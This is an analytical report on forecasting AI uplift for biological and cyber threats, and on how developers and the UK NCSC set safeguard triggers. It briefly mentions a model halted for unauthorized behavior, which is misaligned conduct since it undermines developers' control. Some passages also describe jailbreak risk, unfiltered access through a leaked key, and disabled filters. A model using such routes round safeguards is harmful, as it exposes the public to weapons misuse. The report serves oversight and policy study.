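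All 12 scored questions concerned the same trial, a problem that more respondents would not have solved. Anyone who happened to be pessimistic about novices would have done well on most of the questions. Of the 15 most accurate respondents, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. Superforecasters may be more skilled at this kind of question, but they may also have shared one lucky assumption.

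### Too late on the virology test

o3 matched the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test more than five years before most participants in the July 2025 study of biological risk expected AI to do so. They expected most of the other abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably already reached one of those, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

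Some of this error came from misjudging what AI could already do. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, even the team behind the test did not expect to find that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier. Forecasters who start from an outdated idea of what AI can do will predict new capabilities too late, even if they are right about the pace of progress. An organizer can easily correct this by running the newest models on the test before the survey and giving participants the scores.

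People have made the same error on benchmarks in other fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Scores on a competition mathematics test were in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated (their stated probabilities more closely matched how often things happened), but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

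The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a larger record, since 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four AI measures, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent and specialists 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent and specialists 8.6 percent, which gave them Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

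*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the newest scored comparison, reached a similar conclusion after checking forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. He found this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new forecasts. He also says he underestimated progress himself, citing figures he published in March 2025 for the end of 2026.

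### Why the errors point in opposite directions

A benchmark score can rise as soon as a developer improves the model, but a novice succeeds in a laboratory only if the model gives good advice and the novice asks for it, recognizes it, carries it out and keeps going for weeks. A forecaster who focuses on the quality of the advice may forget what the novice has to do. Active Site's main measure also required success at all three core tasks, and people tend to overestimate how often several things will all go right.

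Forecasters in the tournament also overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 to 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year, but the real figure was 0.01 million. In both cases, as in the laboratory, progress depended on physical work that better software does little to speed up. The comparison with AI is loose, but these results are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally underestimate technological progress.

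Forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions that researchers test. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed more than 53,000 forecasts of the results of social science studies. In the 66 projects with known results, forecasters on average predicted larger effects than the studies found. Their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger, so it makes sense to shrink such forecasts instead of discarding them. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so giving their forecasts extra weight would probably have made the average less accurate.

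Forecasters may also have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after the news that o3 had outscored virologists, when people following the subject had just learned that AI was further ahead than expected. Some respondents may have taken a high test score as a sign of equally large practical uplift. Nobody has tested this explanation. A test would require the same people to forecast both test scores and practical uplift, before and after such news.

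In several contests over five years, forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. The evidence that they overestimate practical uplift from AI is weaker. It comes mainly from one trial, which may understate what AI can do for a determined person. METR (2026) notes that participants may take a long time to learn to use AI well, and that outside developers can need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Some forecasts may have been right about the amount of uplift but wrong about the year.

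For now, forecasters should correct their forecasts of benchmark scores and of trial results differently. On benchmarks, extending the trend is hard to beat. No group in the 2022 tournament outperformed it across the 38 questions, and neither did the median of all forecasts, although the median was much more accurate than individual forecasts. For trial results, it seems wise to start with the control group's success rate in earlier trials and to be suspicious of any forecast that AI will multiply it.

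### How people revised their forecasts

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial's results and each other's forecasts, and 65 of the 77 answered again. The median probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

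The most accurate group's lower estimate is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. Before the results came out, the middle half of its answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, overlapping heavily with everyone else's. The 2022 tournament also found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and views about long-run catastrophes, so skill at forecasting the result of a laboratory trial may not carry over to forecasting epidemics.

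Respondents lowered their estimates of the chance that novices could make a virus much more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. That is reasonable, because an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or a trained attacker, and the trial provides little evidence about either. If a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. This fits a simple model in which a third of the present risk comes from people like the trial's participants and grows fivefold, while the rest stays the same (⅓ × 5 + ⅔ ≈ 2.3).

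Asking for these conditional answers also commits people to a reaction before they know the result. Someone who has said that a fivefold uplift would double the risk cannot easily dismiss the trial if it finds that much uplift.

In the second survey, respondents also forecast what repeats of the trial with newer models would find. The median forecast for success with AI was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the answers ran only from 6 to 7.5 percent. If the repeat again had 77 AI users, five successes would be the only result within that range. Even if the true success rate were 7 percent, the chance of exactly five successes would be about 18 percent. The narrow range therefore measures how closely respondents agreed, and anyone who reads it as the likely range of results will probably be surprised. Seeing the same result and the same set of forecasts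 may have made respondents' answers more similar, whether or not it made them more accurate.

The forecast for 2030 looks too low. A rise from 7 to 11 percent would multiply the odds of success by only about 1.6 over four years of model improvement. Respondents answered before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that model mistakes may partly explain the low uplift, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes. People embarrassed by a recent forecast that was too high may also keep their next one too close to the last result.

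### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a forecast with a result without simply adopting one or the other. A forecaster first has to decide how many participants the original forecast is worth. Suppose the forecast of 27 percent is worth 10. The forecaster then acts as if an earlier trial had seen 2.7 successes among 10 people, and adds the real data, 4 successes among 77:

(2.7 + 4) ÷ (10 + 77) = 6.7 ÷ 87 = 7.7%.

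Before the trial, this forecaster thought the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 percent to more than half. Afterward, the 95 percent range was roughly 3 to 14 percent. The real participants outnumbered the imaginary ones by almost eight to one, so the new estimate was close to the observed 5.2 percent.

The weight of 10 is a judgment, and giving the original forecast the weight of 100 participants instead would make the updated estimate 17.5 percent. But that much confidence in the forecast would be hard to justify, because virologists and superforecasters gave such different answers and the result was so unlikely if the true rate was 27 percent.

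The same calculation for the control group gives 7.2 percent, if the 12 percent forecast counts as much as results from 10 people and is combined with the 5 successes among 76 participants. The forecaster who expected AI to more than double the success rate now expects almost no difference. This revision probably goes too far, because it ignores the signs of uplift on the separate tasks, which Active Site's combined analysis took into account.

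The 7.7 percent figure applies to people like the trial's participants, working for eight weeks with the models of mid-2025. More data of the same kind would make it more precise but would not make it a forecast for newer models. To make that forecast, a forecaster also has to estimate how much the models have changed and how much of that change helps people doing the lab work. People's growing experience with AI also matters, as do any new tools a repeat trial would let them use.

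One way to do this is to assign probabilities to several cases. As an invented example, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that newer models leave the odds of success unchanged, a 40 percent chance that they double them, and a 20 percent chance that they quadruple them. The success rate would then be 7.7, 14.3 or 25 percent, with a weighted average of about 14 percent, twice the survey's median forecast for 2026. Someone who thinks clumsiness was the main obstacle would give more weight to the first case, and someone persuaded by the evidence about bad advice would give more to the other two.

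Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial by early December 2026, so the 7 percent forecast has not been scored. A repeat of the same size could help to choose between 7 and 14 percent as the true rate. Five successes among 77 AI users would be about nine times as likely at 7 percent as at 14 percent, and 11 successes would be about 12 times as likely at 14 percent as at 7 percent. Eight successes would be almost equally likely at either rate.

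## How AI developers use the estimates to decide on safeguards

A developer has to decide how strongly to protect a model while the evidence about uplift is still incomplete. If it waits for proof, people may have access to a dangerous model for a year or more before the safeguards exist, but reacting to every hint blocks biologists and security engineers from ordinary work. It therefore needs a start trigger, at which it begins building stronger safeguards, and a later release trigger, after which it does not release a model without them.

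Neither trigger should require proof that the model is dangerous. Suppose safeguards place a burden C on legitimate users and prevent expected harm B if the model is dangerous. They are worth using when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C ÷ B, which is 5 percent if B is 20 times C. Starting to build safeguards takes engineers' time but doesn't burden users, so an even lower probability can justify it.

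### A timeline with assumed dates

Suppose a developer forecasts a 10 percent chance that its models will give material uplift within 6 months, a 50 percent chance within 12 months and a 90 percent chance within 24 months. Building and testing the safeguards would take 9 months. Once the model exists, a laboratory trial would take 12 months to confirm the uplift. The table shows how early or late the safeguards would be ready.

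| Work starts | Uplift arrives in month 6 | Uplift arrives in month 12 | Uplift arrives in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 months late | 3 months early | 15 months early |
| When a quick test detects the uplift | 9 months late | 9 months late | 9 months late |
| When a laboratory trial confirms it | 21 months late | 21 months late | 21 months late |

Even if work on the safeguards starts now and takes nine months, there is roughly a 30 percent chance that the uplift will arrive before they are ready. Starting three months ago would have cut that chance to 10 percent. If the work starts now but takes 12 months, the chance rises to 50 percent. When safeguards are late, a developer whose release trigger requires them loses time and revenue, while one that releases the model anyway exposes everyone else to the risk.

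Nine months is a realistic assumption. According to Anthropic's online policy history (2026), the company was already building stronger safeguards when it published its plans for them in October 2024. It first used them in May 2025, at least seven months after work began.

A start trigger also requires a forecast of when a model will cross the threshold, which Anthropic struggled to produce. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) carried a model over the threshold. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, that its methods could not predict one with confidence, and that it had relied on rough predictions. It dropped the sixfold figure from the policy.

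A fixed buffer would also give less warning as progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives ninefold growth in effective compute per year as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about ten months (ln 6 ÷ ln 9 = 0.82 years), just enough time to build the safeguards in the example above. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold growth per year, the same increase takes only five months. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing almost twice as fast, so the five-month figure may be more accurate.

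### May 2025: safeguards without proof of uplift

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. At ASL-2, it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and enforces its usage rules. ASL-3 adds classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, tighter security for the model's weights, and payments to people who report jailbreaks.

Anthropic faced the question of whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before those safeguards were in place. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that people might use the model to help create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 without them.

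Anthropic had set its threshold for the planning trial at 2.8 times the control group's score. Opus 4 users scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, which is below the threshold, but the margins of error in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) help to explain why the company acted anyway. The control group scored 25 percent, which puts the threshold at 70 percent. Opus 4 users scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, so their true average could have been above 70. Sonnet 4 users scored 42 percent, plus or minus 11 points, which left them clearly below the threshold. This calculation ignores uncertainty in the control group's score, and including it would make the case for caution somewhat stronger.

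Anthropic called the decision precautionary. A model would get the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that the model did not need them. In February 2026, Anthropic was still highly uncertain whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. In April, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" that threshold, according to hugobowne's notes, *CB Threat Models*. By June, it had concluded that Mythos 5 met it. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the safeguards by 13 months.

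The decision also reduced the evidence about uplift. Anthropic now gives ASL-3 safeguards to any model with general abilities similar to Opus 4's or better, and keeps its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible use of a testing budget if the only goal is to choose safeguards, but it means the company no longer measures novice uplift on the models that matter most to forecasters.

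Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a few hundred other users had them too. Exemptions let scientists do their work, but anyone who steals an exempt user's credentials can also get around the filters.

To judge whether the safeguards were good enough, Anthropic also had to forecast how often they would fail. In May 2025, it predicted that a public jailbreak that worked on nearly all dangerous biology questions, without making the answers much worse, would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months. However, Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that paid testers found privately.

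Anthropic assumes that an attacker without expert training needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a brief gap in the filters would help little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that someone might be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve. Anthropic concedes that it is not confident on this point. If Mowshowitz is right, whether a working jailbreak is ever available matters more than the number of days it is available.

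### February 2026: regular reports instead of fixed triggers

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to applying stated safeguards if a model reached a stated level of ability. When it announced a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that these if-then commitments had pushed it to build better filters and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. The company had also expected its thresholds to create agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but they mostly had not.

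Anthropic described its situation as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left it without a convincing argument that the risk was either low or high, and the Active Site trial had not settled the question. Anthropic could still be cautious itself, but it had only weak evidence to persuade competitors or governments to do the same.

Anthropic's second reason, unrelated to measurement, was that the old policy might eventually have required security that no company could achieve alone. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

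The new policy keeps the thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plans don't depend on what competitors do. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make known weapons. CB-2 covers helping people develop new ones.

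The new policy is weakest on delays. Anthropic promises to delay a model in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot show that it has contained the risk. But these promises apply only to models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research, so a model could give enormous uplift in biology without triggering any of them. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause at any time, but does not commit it to pausing in such a case.

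Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. If it misses a goal, it must publicly explain why, but it does not have to stop anything. On May 5, 2026, ten days before the first phase of some ambitious security research was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 so that the same people could work on more urgent security improvements. That may well have been the right choice, but it shows that the roadmap's dates bind the company only weakly.

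Mowshowitz argues that a commitment is only useful if a company keeps it even when it no longer sees the point of doing so. He takes developers' policies seriously but doesn't expect developers to follow them to the letter. He expects them to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses none. Anthropic's record so far fits this fairly well. It acted on Opus 4 although the model was below its numerical threshold, and it has since rewritten a threshold that its models were approaching.

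Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of using automatic triggers. Each report covers the company's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so its information can be up to seven months old by the time the next one appears. The August 2026 report covers the period to July 15. By early December, its information was nearly five months old. If time horizons double every four months, they would have more than doubled in that time. The company also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which fills part of the gap.

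### What February planned and August found

The policy requires each report to include a part called "Looking forward." In February, this part described plans for monitoring but gave no dates or probabilities for when models would cross the next threshold. Comparing those plans with the August report shows which of the company's assumptions failed. The August findings below come mostly from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

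| Subject | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Where the filters run | Regularly test Anthropic's own service and two cloud platforms, and take stock of where its models are in use | The filters had been off on platforms for human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Stolen access | Watch for leaked credentials, especially from exempt organizations | Contractors had obtained a key that gave access to Mythos Preview without filters for about two weeks |
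| Novel weapons | Develop better tests and descriptions of the threat, and weigh the costs of wider filters | Anthropic had rewritten the threshold and made a rough estimate of the probability |
| Risk from known weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Risk from novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic uses feedback platforms to have people talk to its models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters on these platforms, along with the records that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access during the 11 months this lasted, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Outside vendors had chosen the participants, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the untrained attackers that CB-1 is about.

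Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately sought dangerous answers. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. This gives some reassurance about the past, though it relies on an AI model's search. But Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are similar gaps it does not know about. It also retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low."

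The contractors' access to Mythos Preview is a smaller case of the same problem. In February, Anthropic had planned to watch criminal markets for leaked credentials, but it learned of this leak from an outside tip. In both cases, people reached the model without defeating the filters. A forecast that multiplies uplift by the share of attackers who get past the safeguards will be too low if that share includes only those who use jailbreaks.

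The February report's claims about capabilities proved more accurate, partly because Anthropic had predicted so little. Mowshowitz suggests that the reports project the risk from future models. For example, Anthropic could give a probability that its next report will find that a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. Readers could score that forecast within six months and would learn more from it than from another list of monitoring plans.

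### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold. Most commentary has concentrated on one phrase, but the company changed four things:

| | February 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programs |
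| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What people could use otherwise | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if a well-funded team can use it to do everything, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a team has a 2 percent chance of success on its own, 10 percent with AI and 20 percent with a leading specialist. AI makes success five times as likely, which surely counts as significant help. But the team would still be twice as likely to succeed with the specialist, so the model has not replaced that person and does not meet the threshold.

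The other changes partly offset this by making the threshold stricter. A weapon as damaging as COVID-19 now counts, where previously it had to be far worse. Models are also compared with a fixed 2023 baseline, so small gains from one model to the next add up instead of being judged separately. But the phrase about substitution seems to have decided the outcome. According to The Next Web, the August report concluded that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old phrase, the finding of possible significant uplift would at least have left open whether the models met the threshold.

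Anthropic said it changed the wording to better track the threat it is worried about. This reasoning has some merit, because "significantly help" is so vague that it might cover a model that just summarizes papers quickly, which would benefit any research team. In February, the company had admitted that it did not yet know which kinds of AI assistance would matter most for novel weapons. Naming the shortage of top specialists as the main barrier gives testers something definite to measure. They could use a harmless task to compare teams that have AI with teams that have a specialist.

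Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers no others. A state program that already employs a specialist could use AI to work much faster, and the new threshold would not cover that speedup. Anthropic also changed the wording two weeks before it released Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos 5. Critics therefore want it to be harder to rewrite a threshold when a release is near, though the timing doesn't prove that the company changed the rule to fit the model.

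gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* makes a related objection, that poor tests bias the answer toward "not crossed." When a developer must show that a model has crossed a line, every gap in the evidence counts in favor of the model. The article proposes intermediate warning levels, which would let a developer act on weaker evidence.

Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5, although it judged that the model met only CB-1. The CB-2 label probably affects security more than it affects these protections. For models that cross CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights at about the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Mowshowitz notes that the company still uses ASL-3 security, which does not aim to stop the most capable states. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed CB-2, it would have to discuss in its next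 report whether it met its own recommendation.

The August report also included a rough calculation of the risk from novel weapons. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic gave each capable actor a 1 to 10 percent chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use per decade. The overall risk ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the three high ones gives 1 in 500, which matches the overall range if there are ten such actors.

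This 400-fold range gives little guidance on its own. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end is too low, because governments that expect success are more likely to try, and because weapons can escape by accident. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. This objection matters most for decisions about safeguards, because a developer needs to know how much its model changes that 1 to 10 percent chance, and a single range for the total risk cannot show this.

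Anthropic hesitates to respond with much wider filters because research on new weapons looks a lot like research on new medicines. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from a toxic component of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research. In February, Anthropic doubted that any filter could make the risk very low without doing society more harm than good.

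### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind act early

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in biology, which means the model could meaningfully help novices make known threats. If a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Automated tests give a first indication that a model may have reached a level, and slower studies follow.

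OpenAI used this framework much as Anthropic had used its own. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the company had reversed its earlier, reassuring assessment of biological risk by April 2025. By then, it was warning that its models were close to the High level. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, with the safeguards for that level. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards came three months after the public warning and probably took longer than that to build.

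Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a more explicit early trigger. It defines "critical capability levels" and tests models against a lower alert threshold, which a model should reach before the critical level. On August 1, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google had not established that the model had reached the critical level.

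On paper, a policy with an alert threshold below the critical level comes closest to having separate triggers for starting work on safeguards and for release. How well it works depends on how far apart the two levels are. If models typically take four months to get from the alert threshold to the critical level, and safeguards take nine months to build, the alert comes five months too late. The company would have to set the alert threshold lower or start work based on a forecast, before any model reached the threshold.

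All three companies therefore strengthened safeguards or reported reaching an early warning between May and August 2025, without claiming proof of uplift. They also face similar commercial pressure. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026.

Uplift is no longer the only reason to stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorized behavior by the model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Such behavior can stop a release even if the model gives people no more help with weapons than the previous one did.

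### What outside reviewers could check

In a 2025 review, Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. It saw an advantage in benchmarks because outsiders can compare scores between companies and look at sample questions. The companies published too little about their other tests for outsiders to know what the results meant.

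Benchmarks are a good way to decide when to begin work, since a company can run them on every new model and treat a rising score as a reason to start. But high scores alone cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so Google DeepMind's tests in 2025 were better suited to warning that a model might have crossed one than to determining whether it had.

Anthropic's later decisions on CB-2 have the opposite weakness, since they depend mostly on expert judgment. MCNAIR agreed in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but pointed out that fewer than ten experts may have been involved. Only three had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Even if all three agreed, that result would be statistically compatible with more than 60 percent of similar experts disagreeing with them. If ten experts all agreed, the figure would still be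 about 26 percent.

MCNAIR also suggests that the model may have been under-tested on an automated task in which people and models design genetic sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, which would cost about $50. At MCNAIR's assumed wages for specialists, the human effort was worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much, though MCNAIR's own estimate is 2 to 10 times. The comparison is rough because the model also had a powerful processor to work with, but running the task again with a larger budget would be cheap and would show whether the limit mattered.

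The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is weaker support than it sounds, because they worked from the evidence Anthropic had published. They could find flaws in the reasoning but could not discover any unfavorable results Anthropic might have left out. For other risks, such as models acting on their own, Anthropic had given outside testers a version close to the final Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR found no sign that Anthropic had done the same for chemical and biological weapons.

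Outside reviewers have seen more of the risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but not its sections on weapons. MCNAIR cites a SecureBio review of a recent report as an example to follow. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report has important redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one, but had not done so for the August report.

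An outside review might not have caught the missing filters. The February report left out the feedback platforms, so a reviewer who read only the report would have had no reason to ask about them. Finding such errors requires access to the company's systems and staff as well as its documents.

### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the training of its next one. The company gave different reasons for the two decisions, though news reports often treat them as one.

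Anthropic paused releases because it judged that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for the models it expected to release next. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the general aim, which is to let safety measures keep up with progress. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, gives the specific condition that new models will wait until the classifiers are better at detecting misuse. This condition is a release trigger in the sense used above. Anthropic did not cite a new uplift trial or announce that a model had crossed CB-2.

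The training delay had more to do with security and the models' own behavior. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, and WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as wanting to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety." He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training, was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. The delay works more like a start trigger because it gives the company time to build protections before the model exists.

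Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. Anthropic had already disclosed in October, before its shares went on sale, that it had postponed training by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft. The disclosure is evidence that the company didn't invent the safety explanation afterward, but it doesn't show whether the model would otherwise have been ready on time.

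The pause on releases applies only to new models, so it does not cover Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to the public on November 9, three weeks before the announcement. The company must therefore think that its filters are adequate for Fable 5.2 but not for the next model. That could be right if the next model is much more capable, but it is a forecast about uplift, and others can check it only if Anthropic publishes how much more uplift it expects.

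It would also need to specify how much better the filters have to be. A rule such as "testers must fail to find a broadly effective jailbreak in 1,000 hours of trying" would let outsiders judge whether the company had met its condition. Without such a rule, the public could not easily tell whether Anthropic had ended the pause because the filters had improved or because a competitor had released a stronger model.

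## How governments make and require these forecasts

Governments need the same forecasts as AI developers, although they usually don't control when a model comes out. They use forecasts to decide what to warn people about, what to require by law and what to pay for. Their intelligence agencies also watch likely attackers, so governments have evidence that developers and academics lack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published forecasts of AI's effect on cyber attacks since January 2024, and some are now old enough to check.

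### How the NCSC builds an assessment

The first assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the following two years. NCSC analysts combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Outsiders cannot see the intelligence, so they cannot tell which judgments depend on it. But the intelligence may cover what attackers intend to do, which outside modelers find especially hard to estimate.

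The analysts assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the two years. They also expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the harm, but did not estimate how much. They then rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers with five tasks:

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organized criminals | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
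|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from a low base) |
| Making malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from a low base) |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
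| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Splitting the forecast by attacker and task is good practice because a single rating would hide most of the differences. But the ratings are expert judgments made without a control group, and the NCSC does not define how large each level of uplift is. Its key ranks "moderate uplift" below plain "uplift," which few readers would guess. One entry, "realistic possibility of uplift," gives a probability instead of a size.

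The table also conflicts with the text on malware. According to the text, any limited uplift would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable, but in the table, novices gain more than organized criminals. If AI turned out to help novices write malware, the NCSC could be judged right by the table and wrong by the text.

The second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. It concentrates on how AI would help attackers find and exploit software flaws, and has no such table. A third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends the forecasts to 2028.

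### Words tied to probabilities

The NCSC takes its probability words from a scale that British intelligence analysts share. These are the ranges, with a judgment from one of the first two assessments where there is one:

| Term | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defense by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
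| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defenses lag |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Criminals' use of AI to gain access adds to the ransomware threat |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI tools for breaking into networks reach a wider range of attackers by 2027 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years of January 2024 |

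Scales like this address the problem that people use the same words to mean different probabilities. In 1951, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the wording.

A reader can use a fixed scale to turn the words into numbers and score the forecast. If "unlikely" means 30 percent, its Brier score is 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does.

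The scale works only if writers and readers keep to it. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "unlikely" that AI will fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. On the scale, "unlikely" means at least a one-in-four chance, which is probably more than the writer intended. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, used a phrase that isn't on the scale when he warned in November of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

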